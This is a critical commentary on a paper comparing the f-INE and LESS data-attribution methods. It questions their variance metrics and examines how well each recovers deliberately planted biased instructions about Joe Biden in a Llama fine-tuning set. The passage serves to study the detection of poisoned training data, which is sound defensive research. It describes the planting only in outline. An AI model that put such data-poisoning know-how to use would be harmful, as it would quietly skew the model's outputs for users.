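A lower coefficient of variation doesn't show that the ranking was more stable, because adding the same constant to every score can lower the coefficient without changing the ranking. f-INE may benefit from a similar effect, because keeping the most extreme $\mu$ pushes its scores away from zero, while many LESS scores may be close to zero. On MNIST, f-INE selected more similar sets of images across seeds than older methods did, but Panda and colleagues report no top-k overlap or rank correlation for Llama.

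Lower variability also doesn't make a ranking valid. The search for the planted instructions provides better evidence of validity. For Joe Biden, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance. f-INE therefore found at least eight more of the 50 instructions than LESS, averaged over three runs. Panda and colleagues didn't remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, so the result shows that f-INE can find this kind of planted data but not that its scores predict the effects of removing examples.

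The f-INE paper attributes the method's advantage to its use of the whole distribution of gradient similarities. In one biased training example, the instruction asked for a story about Biden's childhood and the response included mild criticism. f-INE scored this example 2.64 and LESS scored it only 0.04, because the two sets of similarities had nearly the same average but one had a long tail.

According to the paper, however, the tail came from the batches without the instruction. A batch had 64 examples, so adding one more could change its average similarity only slightly and couldn't easily remove a long tail. Unless the paper swapped the two sets' labels, the high score may be due more to the other examples in the batches than to the instruction. Repeating the calculation on the same checkpoints with new random batches would test this without more training.
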